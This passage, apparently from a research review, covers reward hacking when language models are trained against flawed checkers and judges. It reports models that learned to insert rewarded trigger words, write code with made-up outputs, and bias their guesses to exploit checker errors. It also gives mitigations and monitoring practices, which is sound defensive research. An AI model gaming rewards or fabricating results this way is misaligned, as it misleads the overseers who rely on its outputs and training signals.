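Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time at the same sampling setting, so the last checker made them far worse. When rewarded for the word "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output. When rewarded for "Certainly", they mostly put the word in front of ordinary reasoning. Accuracy still improved, but it stopped improving early because nearly every answer was getting the full reward.

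Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which measures whether answers containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than other answers to the same question. Triggers with a negative value can cause collapse, but usually only if the model already produces them often. Of two three-word phrases with nearly the same negative value, one appeared in 12.8% of answers before training and led to a final accuracy of about 2%, while the other appeared in 5.9% and led to about 89%. The "python" error was also harmless to another Qwen model, which never wrote the word during training.

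A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much it will harm training. When the experimenters made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained models ended up worse. The models probably learned from the one-sided error to guess consistently too high or too low.

Errors tied to length were less harmful in this study. A checker that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths mostly slowed training, apparently because the models had difficulty producing answers within that range. The damage was greatest when the range was close to the models' usual length. A scorer that favours longer answers may be easier to exploit, since a model only has to keep writing.

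This changes which combination of scorers is best. The earlier cascade, which accepted every output that passed the keyword check and sent the rest to the judge, was 82% accurate. If used as a reward, it would reinforce inserting the keywords, regardless of the judge's verdict. Requiring a pass from both scorers was only 74.5% accurate, but the model would have to exploit both. The factor for random errors doesn't account for exploitation, so it favours the cascade, at 0.64 against 0.49.

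Occasional use of a trusted checker helps. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on one training step in ten, the runs that had levelled off early mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse required using the exact checker on every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Retraining a judge to resist known tricks is another partial solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which retraining cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42, but a new search found inputs that still fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time. They also note that neither CARE nor the other aggregation methods they review for correlated judges has been tested as a reward in training.

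They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. But in the runs where the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500, so a team should also label a small sample within the first few dozen steps and at regular intervals afterwards. The team should stop the run if the combined score keeps rising while the share of good outputs doesn't.
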